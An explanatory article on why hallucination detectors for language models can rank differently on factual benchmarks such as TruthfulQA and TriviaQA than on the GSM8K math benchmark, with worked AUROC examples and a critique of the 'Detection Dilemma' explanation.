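# Why hallucination detectors can trade off between factual and mathematical benchmarks

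## Detectors, benchmarks and how detection is scored

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones, so someone who cannot check an answer can't tell from its style whether to trust it. The detector gives its estimate as a number, which other software can use to withhold the answer or pass it to a person.

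Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some detectors do well on factual questions and worse on mathematical word problems, while others do the reverse, so a detector chosen for its score on one benchmark may be a poor choice for another use. The cause could be the detectors, the kinds of mistake each benchmark provokes, the data researchers train detectors on, or the way they measure success.

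### What a detector takes in and gives out

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a test bed that runs sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets, defines the task as judging a model's answer to a question. An ideal detector returns 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with the truth and 1 if it does not. Real detectors return a score on a continuous scale, where a higher score means a higher risk. One of the simplest prompts the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and subtracts that rating from 1, so a confidence of 0.8 becomes a risk of 0.2. The score covers the whole answer. Some researchers score single sentences or claims instead, but it is hard to define these smaller units the same way for a trivia answer and a page of algebra.

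To evaluate the scores, one needs a label for every answer. Li and colleagues give a second language model the question, the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones, and have it mark each reply as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They exclude abstentions from the scoring. A hallucination here is any answer marked wrong against a reference, whatever the cause of the error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. By that definition, TruthfulQA measures factuality, not hallucination. The distinction is sensible, but one cannot make it just by comparing an answer with a reference.

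### Factual and logical errors

A factual error states something false about the world. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It wrongly replied that they may develop arthritis. A reader needs to know the effects of knuckle cracking to spot this mistake, because neither the question nor the wording of the reply reveals it.

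A logical error is a step that does not follow from the premises, including an arithmetic mistake. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) gives an example. A user lists one peach, one strawberry, one banana, one carrot, two apples and four grapes, and asks how many fruits that makes. The model includes the carrot and adds 1+1+1+1+2+4 to get 11. The sum is 10, and without the carrot the right answer is 9. A reader can find the addition error by redoing the sum, without outside knowledge.

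Shapiro and colleagues classify both mistakes as logical because the carrot is misclassified during a reasoning task. But "a carrot is a fruit" is also a false statement about the world, and looking it up would expose the error, while redoing the sum would not. A single answer can therefore contain both logical and factual errors, and the label "wrong" does not show which kind occurred.

### Three benchmarks

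TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, with a median length of nine words. Lin and colleagues wrote them to elicit misconceptions that appear in human writing, which a model trained to imitate that writing tends to pick up. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without filtering them this way. The model answers in a sentence, and each question comes with a list of true answers, a list of false ones and a supporting source. In the original study, the three researchers judged the answers themselves. They also trained a smaller GPT-3 as a judge, and it agreed with human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, even if it is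 only "No comment".

The same paper contrasts these misconceptions with a failed multiplication. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Lin and colleagues attributed this error to imperfect learning, which a larger model should improve on. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true and unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Across the model families they tested in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

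*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is much bigger, and its questions are less tricky. It has about 95,000 questions with answers, gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Joshi and colleagues published the set as a reading test, with documents in which to find each answer. Li and colleagues use it for open-ended question answering with short replies, which in effect tests recall. Most of the answers are names. In a sample of 200, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, very often people or places, and only 4% were numerical. Dates are more common in the questions, about a third of which mention a time. Joshi and colleagues check a reply by matching it against the reference answer and, where the answer has a Wikipedia article,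 the other names Wikipedia lists for it. A second measure gives partial credit for shared words.

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, about 1,000 of which are reserved for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired contractors to write the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and ends in one number. In a typical easy problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must add 48 and 24 to get the total of 72. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of model tests, scores only the final answer, by exact match, so a flawed solution that reaches the right number passes. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to state the answer directly, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6%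 when it wrote out the steps first.

Arithmetic errors were common enough in 2021 that researchers gave their models a calculator, but a calculator doesn't help when the method is wrong. In one problem, three German shepherds each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs each eat 3 kilograms. The correct weekly total is 147 kilograms. A model with 175 billion parameters multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added 35 and 21, and answered 56. Its arithmetic was correct, but it left out the number of dogs of each breed.

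| | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | About a sentence | A name or short phrase | Several lines of working, then a number |
| Steps | Usually none written out | Usually none written out | 2 to 8 |
| How the answer is checked | A person or model compares it with true and false references | Text match, allowing for aliases | Final number only |
| Typical mistake | A popular misconception | The wrong person, place or title | A slip in a sum, or a quantity left out |

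Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, call TruthfulQA fact-intensive and GSM8K logic-intensive. TriviaQA is also fact-intensive, since success on it, as on TruthfulQA, depends mainly on knowing facts. However, learning what people have written helps a model on TriviaQA but can lead it to repeat common misconceptions on many TruthfulQA questions.

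### Families of detector

Internal-state detectors use a model's hidden activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a question and producing an answer. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of answers already labelled right or wrong. SAPLMA, one of the detectors in Li and colleagues' collection, is a probe of this kind. HaloScope, also in the collection, looks for a direction in the activations that separates likely errors from other answers, estimates labels from that separation, and trains a classifier on them. Both detectors need access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally give.

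Reasoning checkers judge whether the written steps of a solution follow from one another. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues built an early one, a language model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. They used this verifier to choose the best of 100 attempts, but the probability can also serve as a risk score. It is uncertain whether such a model follows the argument. Their verifiers remained effective even when much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions, so they inferred that a verifier may often rely on fairly coarse rules of thumb.

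Sampling-based detectors run the same question through the model several times and measure how much the answers disagree. They don't need access to the model's internal workings, but every extra answer takes time and money.

Token-probability detectors use the probability that the model assigned to each token as it wrote. The best-known measure is perplexity. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

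$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1.

Evidence checkers compare the answer with outside documents, such as encyclopedia articles or web search results. They can correct an error that the model makes consistently, if the search finds a good source. None of the sixteen detectors in Li and colleagues' comparison works this way.

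Papers define these families differently. Song and colleagues count token probabilities as internal signals, along with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they require, and the category requiring the most access includes only methods that use activations or similar internal signals. A claim that "internal" detectors fail at mathematics can therefore refer to different methods in different papers.

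The length of an answer affects some of these scores. Suppose a model gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.9 except for one doubtful token, which gets 0.1. In an answer of three tokens, about the usual length for TriviaQA, the doubtful token raises the perplexity from 1.11 to 2.31. In a solution of 100 tokens, an ordinary length for GSM8K, it raises the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.14, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Li and colleagues also average the activations over all the tokens of an answer by default, which may make a single bad step hard to detect for the same reason. Shapiro and colleagues designed their token-probability detector with this problem in mind. It treats the probabilities as a time series and concentrates on the 15% of positions where its network responds most strongly.

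### Scoring the scores

The usual yardstick for a detector is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plainer meaning. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random from the benchmark. AUROC is the chance that the detector gave the wrong one the higher risk score. Guessing earns 50% and a perfect ordering earns 100%. With $m$ wrong answers scored $w_i$ and $n$ right answers scored $r_j$,

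$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } w_i > r_j \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{number of ties})}{m \times n}.$$

In this example, a detector gives three wrong answers risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes nine pairs. A 1 in the table marks a pair that the detector ordered correctly, with the higher score on the wrong answer.

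| | Right answer, 0.7 | Right answer, 0.3 | Right answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. Both failures come from the right answer that scored 0.7, which the detector rated as more suspicious than two of the wrong answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave the result at 78%. It also does not depend on a threshold, the score above which a user would reject an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three wrong answers and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three with the same false alarm. Shapiro and colleagues instead use macro-F1 as their main measure, which grades yes-or-no verdicts made at a fixed threshold, so their figures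 are not comparable with AUROC figures from other studies.

The two answers in a pair usually belong to different questions. A detector can therefore get part of its AUROC from identifying questions that the model tends to get wrong, without detecting any error in the answer itself.

### What counts as a trade-off

Two detectors trade off when their ranking reverses, so that A beats B on one benchmark and loses to B on the other. This invented example gives AUROC in per cent:

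| | Factual benchmark | Mathematical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 | 70 |
| Detector B | 65 | 75 |

A leads B by 15 points on facts but trails it by 5 on mathematics, so someone who needs a detector for both has to give up some performance on one. If B scored 60 on mathematics instead of 75, both detectors would do worse on mathematics than on facts, but there would be no trade-off, because A would beat B on both benchmarks.

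Difficulty and reversal are separate matters, and they can occur together. If A scored 80 and 60 while B scored 70 and 65, mathematics would be harder for both and the ranking would still flip. It is also possible for each detector to have a different favourite benchmark without any trade-off. Suppose that A scores 85 on facts and 80 on mathematics, and B scores 60 and 70. It would be true to say that A does better on facts and B does better on mathematics, if each is compared only with itself. A would still be the better detector for both jobs. The test is whether A's lead over B changes sign between the columns:

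$$(A_{\text{facts}} - B_{\text{facts}}) \times (A_{\text{maths}} - B_{\text{maths}}) < 0.$$

Song and colleagues report a reversal that meets this test. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 79.3% on TruthfulQA, and V-STaR, which they class as a reasoning checker, reached 63.9%. On GSM8K, HaloScope fell to 70.4% and V-STaR rose to 76.6%. The leads of 15 and 6 points are well above the margins of roughly 1 to 2.5 points they give for each figure, and the same reversal appears on answers from Llama 2, an older model from Meta. However, SAPLMA, which uses hidden activations as HaloScope does, scored close to 60% on both benchmarks with Qwen, below V-STaR each time. The results therefore do not establish a general reversal between internal-state detectors and reasoning checkers.

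## The view that each detector reads only one kind of signal

Song and colleagues attribute the reversal to the input each kind of detector takes, and call the problem the "Detection Dilemma". In their account, a model's internal states show how certain it is. A detector that reads them can catch a fact the model only half remembers, but it misses faulty logic that the model writes confidently. A reasoning checker can catch the faulty logic, but it accepts a coherent argument that starts from a false premise. If this is right, better engineering of either kind of detector will not close the gap, because its input lacks the necessary information.

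The dog-food problem from GSM8K, in which a model left out the number of dogs, shows how the first failure could happen. Each line of the working followed naturally from the one before, so the model may have given every token a high probability. If that probability were 0.97, the perplexity would be 1.03, close to the minimum of 1, and a detector that measured only certainty would rate the answer as safe. A checker that compared the working with the question could detect the omission.

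The opposite failure could occur if a model answered the TruthfulQA question about knuckle cracking with this argument: cracking a knuckle grinds the bones of the joint together, the grinding wears away their cartilage, and the loss of cartilage makes the joint arthritic, so people who crack their knuckles a lot develop arthritis. The conclusion follows from the steps, but the first step is false, since the noise comes from gas in the fluid of the joint. A checker that looks only at how the steps connect would miss the error. A detector that reads the model's internal states might catch it if the model was unsure about the first step. If the model had thoroughly absorbed the misconception, neither detector would catch it, and Song and colleagues regard such confident, coherent falsehoods as the most dangerous kind.

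### How SAPLMA, HaloScope and V-STaR produce a score

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made the case for looking inside the model before Song and colleagues, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They pointed out that a model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue by calling this an old misconception. If it has written that the Earth orbits the sun, it is more likely to move on to other planets. Predicting the next words well therefore requires some internal record of whether the last sentence was true, which they designed SAPLMA to read.

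One detector is a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on 6,084 statements about six topics, each labeled true or false. One statement gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1, and its false partner gives it as 34. A language model processes each statement, and the detector takes as input the activations of one layer at the final word, a list of 4,096 numbers. It returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the statement is true. Subtracting that number from 1 gives a risk score.

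Azaria and Mitchell always tested the network on a topic they had left out of its training. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 83% on Llama 2. They also trained the same kind of classifier on text encodings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which reached only 54%. The statements and labels were identical, so the advantage must come from the classifier's input. This is good evidence for the factual half of the view, although OPT may simply know more facts than BERT.

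SAPLMA's score is not a measure of certainty. Its network picks up something from the activations other than the probability of the words. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times the probability it gave "The world is round and rotates", probably because the first phrase is short and common, but SAPLMA rated the false statement 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, wanted to train a similar classifier without labelled answers. They start with a collection of a model's answers, some true and some false. For each one, they record the activations of one layer at the last token, after the model has read the question and answer together. They subtract the average from every list of activations, so that each answer becomes a point around a common centre. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which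 the points spread out most, and a number $s_j$ for the amount of spread along each. An answer with centred activations $f_i$ gets the score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j \,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

where $\langle f_i, v_j\rangle$ is how far the answer lies along direction $v_j$. In an invented case with two activations per answer, let the only direction be (0.6, 0.8) and set its $s$ to 1. An answer at (3, 4) lies 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units along it and scores 25. An answer at (1, 0.5) lies 1 unit along it and scores 1.

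Du and colleagues assume that errors lie farther from the centre, as they might if most answers were true and the false ones were unusual. They treat answers above a threshold as probable errors and the rest as probably true, then train a small network on these estimated labels to predict how likely a new answer is to be true. They choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold using a separate set of 100 question-answer pairs.

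This procedure does not refer to certainty or distinguish facts from logic. It could detect any mistake that moves the activations far enough in the right directions, including a missed multiplication. Du and colleagues did not test it on mathematics, since their four datasets covered only question answering and reading comprehension.

In *V-STaR*, which comes from a different line of work, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve a model's performance in mathematics and programming by having it write many solutions to a problem and picking the best. They first train a model on GSM8K's reference solutions and have it write 16 attempts at each training problem. A mathematics attempt counts as correct if its final number matches the reference, and a programming attempt if it passes a set of tests. They add the correct attempts to the training data for the model that writes solutions,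 and all the attempts, right and wrong, to the training data for the verifier. They repeat this cycle three times, so the verifier also learns from the mistakes of better solvers.

The verifier is itself a language model. For a problem $x$, Hosseini and colleagues pair a correct solution $y^+$ with an incorrect one $y^-$ and apply direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other. Let $V$ be the verifier's probability for a solution and $G$ the probability under a fixed copy of the model from which the verifier started. Training reduces the loss

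$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{V(y^+|x)}{G(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{V(y^-|x)}{G(y^-|x)}\right).$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the verifier may depart from the copy. The loss falls when the verifier favours the correct solution over the incorrect one more strongly than the copy does. Hosseini and colleagues score a new solution $y$ by $V(y|x)$, the probability that the verifier generates it, so a low probability means a high risk.

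V-STaR therefore does not test whether each step follows from the last. A solution that reaches the right number through a bad step is labeled correct in its training data. V-STaR can also use facts its underlying language model learned, so a false premise could lower a solution's score just as a bad inference could. By this description, "coherence" is a loose name for what V-STaR measures.

The score also depends on the solution's length. If the verifier gives every token a probability of 0.9, a solution of 100 tokens scores about 200 times as high as one of 150 tokens, even if both are correct. This matters less when all the candidates answer the same problem, as Hosseini and colleagues intended, but AUROC compares answers to different problems, whose solutions can vary a good deal in length. Song and colleagues do not explain how they adapted V-STaR to compare answers across problems,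 or to TruthfulQA, where an answer usually has no written steps.

### The experiment

Song and colleagues collected answers from Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each. They limited answers to 300 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0.8. Two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, independently judged whether each answer was a hallucination, and human experts settled disagreements. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of the three detectors described above.

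| Model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaloScope | 79.31 | 81.52 | 70.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAPLMA | 59.66 | 62.36 | 59.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | V-STaR | 63.91 | 71.09 | 76.55 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 | 65.79 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SAPLMA | 57.41 | 60.32 | 58.64 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | V-STaR | 61.28 | 68.83 | 74.38 |

HaloScope beats V-STaR on TruthfulQA by 15.40 points with Qwen and 17.36 with Llama, but trails it on GSM8K by 6.19 and 8.59 points. Song and colleagues treat these reversals as the main evidence for the dilemma. To address it, they propose a detector that combines both kinds of input, which outscored every other detector in their table.

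Song and colleagues probably took five of their baseline figures for Llama from the HaloScope paper. The figures match to the second decimal place, including HaloScope's own 78.64 on TruthfulQA and 77.40 on TriviaQA. In that paper, Du and colleagues used the model's most likely answers, not random samples at a temperature of 0.8. They also labelled an answer as true when an automatic measure of its similarity to the reference exceeded 0.5, without AI judges or experts. A new run with different answers and labels would be very unlikely to reproduce all five figures exactly. If the figures were carried over, the 17.36-point lead comes from comparing detectors that scored different answers under different labels. The Qwen figures are better evidence because Du and colleagues did not test Qwen, so those figures cannot have come from the same paper.

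### What the other figures imply

SAPLMA is the simplest test of whether all internal-state detectors show the trade-off. With Qwen, it scored almost the same on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. It trailed V-STaR on all three benchmarks with both models, so there is no trade-off between these two detectors. If Song and colleagues had chosen SAPLMA instead of HaloScope to represent internal states, they would have found only that reasoning checkers work better.

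V-STaR, the reasoning checker, outscores SAPLMA on both benchmarks, but its lead with Qwen grows from 4.25 points on TruthfulQA to 16.83 on GSM8K, and it grows by a similar amount with Llama. A defender of the view could cite this larger advantage on mathematics as support. But SAPLMA's score barely changes between the benchmarks, so almost all of the growth comes from V-STaR scoring higher on GSM8K.

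SAPLMA's low scores may also reflect how Song and colleagues set it up. They do not specify whether they trained it on Azaria and Mitchell's statements or on answers to the benchmarks. Researchers have also used the name SAPLMA for different procedures. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that averages the activations over all the tokens, whereas Azaria and Mitchell used only those for the final word. Azaria and Mitchell warned that the activations in a longer response may mix correct and incorrect information, and suggested subtracting the activations after the previous statement from those after the current one. Worked math solutions are longer responses of this kind, so a weak result on GSM8K may show only that SAPLMA needs adapting.

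V-STaR's results on TriviaQA are harder to reconcile with this view. TriviaQA's short answers contain no argument to check, so a detector that tested only coherence should do little better than guessing. With Qwen, V-STaR scored 71.09% on TriviaQA, 5.46 points below its score on GSM8K and 7.18 points above its score on TruthfulQA. With both Qwen and Llama, the gap between the two factual benchmarks is larger than the gap between TriviaQA and GSM8K. Something other than whether an answer contains logical steps must therefore account for much of V-STaR's weakness on TruthfulQA.

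HaloScope's results do not match the description of internal states as a gauge of certainty either. A model that has often read one of TruthfulQA's misconceptions could well repeat it with confidence, so a gauge of certainty should do poorly on that benchmark. HaloScope was the best of the five baselines on TruthfulQA. Its score on GSM8K was lower but still the second best. With Qwen, the drop was 9 points and left the score well above guessing, so Song and colleagues overstate it when they describe internal-state methods as ineffective in mathematics.

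The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one detector of each kind, and the two differ in much more than their inputs. Hosseini and colleagues designed V-STaR for mathematics and code, and trained it on GSM8K's own training problems. Du and colleagues developed HaloScope on question answering. The same reversal would appear if each detector did best on the kind of task its designers had in mind, even if activations and written steps were equally informative about both kinds of error. Separating these explanations would require training the same type of classifier on each input, with the same answers and labels. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT comes close, but their paper doesn't include a similar comparison for mathematics.

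Other results also suggest that these families of detectors are too broad to explain much of the trade-off. In Song and colleagues' own table, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy switch order between TruthfulQA and GSM8K, though both compare repeated answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared detectors that read internal states and found that the best one changed with the dataset, the model and the task. More elaborate methods had no clear advantage over simple linear probes.

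### Signs of faulty reasoning in the activations

If internal states revealed only uncertainty about facts, a detector that used them would struggle to catch a wrong solution that reads well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, built a detector for such solutions. They tested it on two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before giving an answer.

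Their method starts from the way a language model chooses each token. The text passes through a stack of layers, and normally only the output of the last layer becomes a set of probabilities for the next token. A technique known as the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Sun and colleagues compare several late layers with the last one. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Averaging over a set of late layers $J$ and over the tokens $t$ in a written step $c_k$ gives the step's "reasoning score":

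$$R_k = \frac{1}{|c_k|}\sum_{t \in c_k}\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\text{JSD}\big(q_{\text{last}}(t),\, q_j(t)\big).$$

Here $q_j(t)$ stands for the probabilities at layer $j$. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the last layer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One late layer gives the same probabilities, so its divergence is 0. Another gives 0.5 and 0.5, so its divergence is about 0.10. The average for this token is about 0.05.

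Sun and colleagues interpret a high reasoning score as a sign that the model is still working something out in its late layers, and a low score as a sign of shallow pattern matching. To check this, they took 300 problems from GSM8K and added to each a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. GPT-4o then marked the steps in which the remark had misled the model. Those steps had significantly lower reasoning scores than the others. Sun and colleagues used only solutions that ended in the right answer, so the gap can't be explained by whether the final answer was right.

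A high score was not always good, however. In wrong solutions, very high scores often marked a step in which the model "corrected" something that was already right. Sun and colleagues therefore built their detector, RHD, from four quantities:

$$H = \alpha_1 A + \alpha_2 F + \alpha_3 B + \alpha_4 P.$$

$A$ is the average reasoning score of the whole solution. $F$ is how much the score fluctuates in the first half, relative to its average there. $B$ measures how often the last quarter of the solution draws on earlier steps with unusually low or high scores, according to the model's attention weights. $P$ is the correlation between the reasoning score and perplexity from step to step. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$ are between 0 and 1, and a larger $H$ means a higher risk.

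They tested RHD on ReTruthQA, a dataset they assembled from mathematics questions, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The mathematical part has 57 competition problems, and for the main test they kept one right and one wrong solution to each. The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the detectors they compared on these problems. Two of the detectors, the step graders, are process reward models, which are language models trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution.

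| Detector | What it reads | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHD | Activations, attention and token probabilities | 79.78 | 72.92 |
| EigenScore | Activations from repeated answers | 75.39 | 67.06 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | Written solution | 75.13 | 66.04 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 70.25 | 65.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K | Written steps | 66.01 | 57.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Written steps | 55.63 | 54.16 |

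The detectors ranked in the reverse of the order that the Detection Dilemma predicts. RHD and EigenScore, which read internal states, came first and second with both models, while the two detectors trained to check mathematical steps came last of the six. RHD was also useful outside mathematics, reaching 73.61% and 72.55% on the questions that combine several facts. On science questions with the 7B model, however, it scored 65.28%, below GPT-4o's 70.45%.

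Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that Sun and colleagues filtered out the mistakes a reasoning checker would catch most easily. They wanted errors that would persuade a reader, so they had GPT-4o mini remove solutions whose reasoning was clearly illogical. In borderline cases, two people had five minutes to find the error in a mathematical solution, and the solution stayed in the dataset if they missed it. The step graders might well have beaten RHD on an ordinary sample of errors.

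That reply explains the low scores of the step graders but not the high score of RHD. Internal-state detectors such as RHD are supposed to miss wrong solutions that read well. Even the narrower claim that measures of certainty miss confident bad logic, while other internal signals can reveal it, is too strong for ReTruthQA. Perplexity, a plain measure of certainty, scored 70.25% there with the 7B model.

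Defenders can object more strongly to the size of the test and the tuning of the detector. With 57 right and 57 wrong solutions, the standard error of an AUROC near 80% is about 4 points, so RHD's lead over EigenScore and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Its leads of about 14 and 24 points over the step graders are too large for that. Sun and colleagues also tuned the weights separately for each subject and model, trying 14,641 combinations of values in steps of 0.1. They chose the weights by two-fold validation, which checks the settings chosen on each half of the data against the other half, but 57 problems is a small number for such a large search.

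The chosen weights also complicate the explanation in terms of deep and shallow reasoning. For the mathematical test in the table, the average reasoning score received a weight of 0 with both models, so RHD's result came from the other three quantities. All three depend on dividing the written solution into steps and comparing one step with another. RHD could therefore be called partly a reasoning checker, although it never evaluates whether a step is valid, and every number it compares comes from inside the model. If it counts as both kinds of detector, the division on which the dilemma depends is not sharp.

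Like Sun and colleagues, other researchers have looked for reasoning errors inside the model. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, list Sun and colleagues' work alongside linear probes trained to catch mistakes early in a chain of reasoning. It is less clear how well RHD carries over to other models and problems. Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, ran it on mathematical problems with two other reasoning models and obtained only 64.15% on Qwen3-8B and 57.63% on a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They also tested HaloScope. With the Qwen model, it beat RHD on TruthfulQA but lost to it on mathematics, and with the Llama model the results were reversed. Since both detectors read internal states, a trade-off can arise within one family of detectors, and its direction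 can depend on the model that wrote the answers.

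## The view that benchmarks contain different mixtures of errors

A detector may catch some kinds of wrong answers more easily than others. If one benchmark contains mostly mistakes that detector A catches, and another contains mostly mistakes that detector B catches, the ranking will reverse even though neither detector has changed. This could explain why the ranking of HaloScope and RHD depends on which model wrote the answers, since different models make different mistakes.

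### How the mixture sets the ranking

The argument rests on a property of AUROC. Suppose a benchmark yields $m$ wrong answers and $n$ right ones, and $m_k$ of the wrong answers are of type $k$. Those $m_k$ answers form $m_k \times n$ pairs with the right answers. Let $A_k$ be the detector's AUROC on these pairs alone, so that it orders $m_k\, n\, A_k$ of them correctly. Adding up the correctly ordered pairs for every type and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

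$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, n\, A_k}{m\, n} = p_1 A_1 + p_2 A_2 + \dots + p_K A_K,$$

where $p_k = m_k/m$ is the share of wrong answers that belong to type $k$. A detector's AUROC is therefore exactly the weighted average of its AUROC on each type of error, as long as every type faces the same right answers.

An invented example shows how different mixtures of errors can reverse a ranking of detectors. An error is stable if the model gives the same wrong answer when asked again, and unstable if the wrong answer changes between samples. Detector S compares repeated answers, so its AUROC is only 55% on stable errors but 85% on unstable ones. Detector E looks for evidence in documents, and its AUROC is 90% on stable errors and 55% on unstable ones.

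| Mixture of errors | Detector S | Detector E |
|---|---|---|
| 80% stable, 20% unstable | 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 85 = 61 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83 |
| 20% stable, 80% unstable | 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 85 = 79 | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 55 = 62 |

E leads by 22 points on one benchmark and trails by 17 on the other. The ranking reverses when about 46% of the errors are stable.

A reversal requires each detector to be better than the other on at least one type of error. If E beat S on both types, it would win under every mixture. Showing that some errors are hard to detect is therefore not enough to explain a reversal. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats across samples and found clear limitations in all four detection methods it tested. A benchmark full of such errors might lower all four scores without changing their order.

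In practice, moving from TriviaQA to GSM8K changes the right answers as well as the wrong ones. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in medical machine learning, sets out the fuller formula for two groups. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the wrong answers and $r_g$ its share of the right ones, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w_1 r_1 A_{11} + w_2 r_2 A_{22} + w_1 r_2 A_{12} + w_2 r_1 A_{21},$$

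where $A_{gh}$ is the chance that a wrong answer from group $g$ gets a higher risk score than a right answer from group $h$. The last two terms compare answers across groups. Because of them, a detector can beat its rival within each group and still lose overall, as *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out.

As an explanation, the simpler formula also has the weakness that it holds for any classification of errors, even a useless one. If "TriviaQA errors" were one type and "GSM8K errors" another, the formula would fit every reversal perfectly. It explains a reversal only if the same types of error occur on both benchmarks and a detector's score on each type is roughly the same on both.

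There is some evidence that different mixtures of errors do not fully explain the trade-off. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared several statistics of a model's internal states on questions about history, counting and mathematics. For the most severe level of factual error, Hidden Score and Matrix Entropy did best on mathematics, with AUROCs of 92%, while Attention Score did best on history (75%) and counting (65%). The best statistic changed with the subject even though the type and severity of the error were nominally the same. A finer classification of errors might remove this discrepancy. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many hallucination benchmarks, accordingly treats a score as describing a detector and a benchmark together, and it includes the annotation rule and the metric in the benchmark along with the questions.

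### Systematic and variable error

*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin et al., 2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds. "Data-driven" hallucinations come from flawed or incomplete knowledge acquired in training, and "reasoning-driven" ones come from failures during generation, such as logical inconsistencies. The paper's mathematics divides errors differently, although these descriptions resemble the distinction between factual and logical errors.

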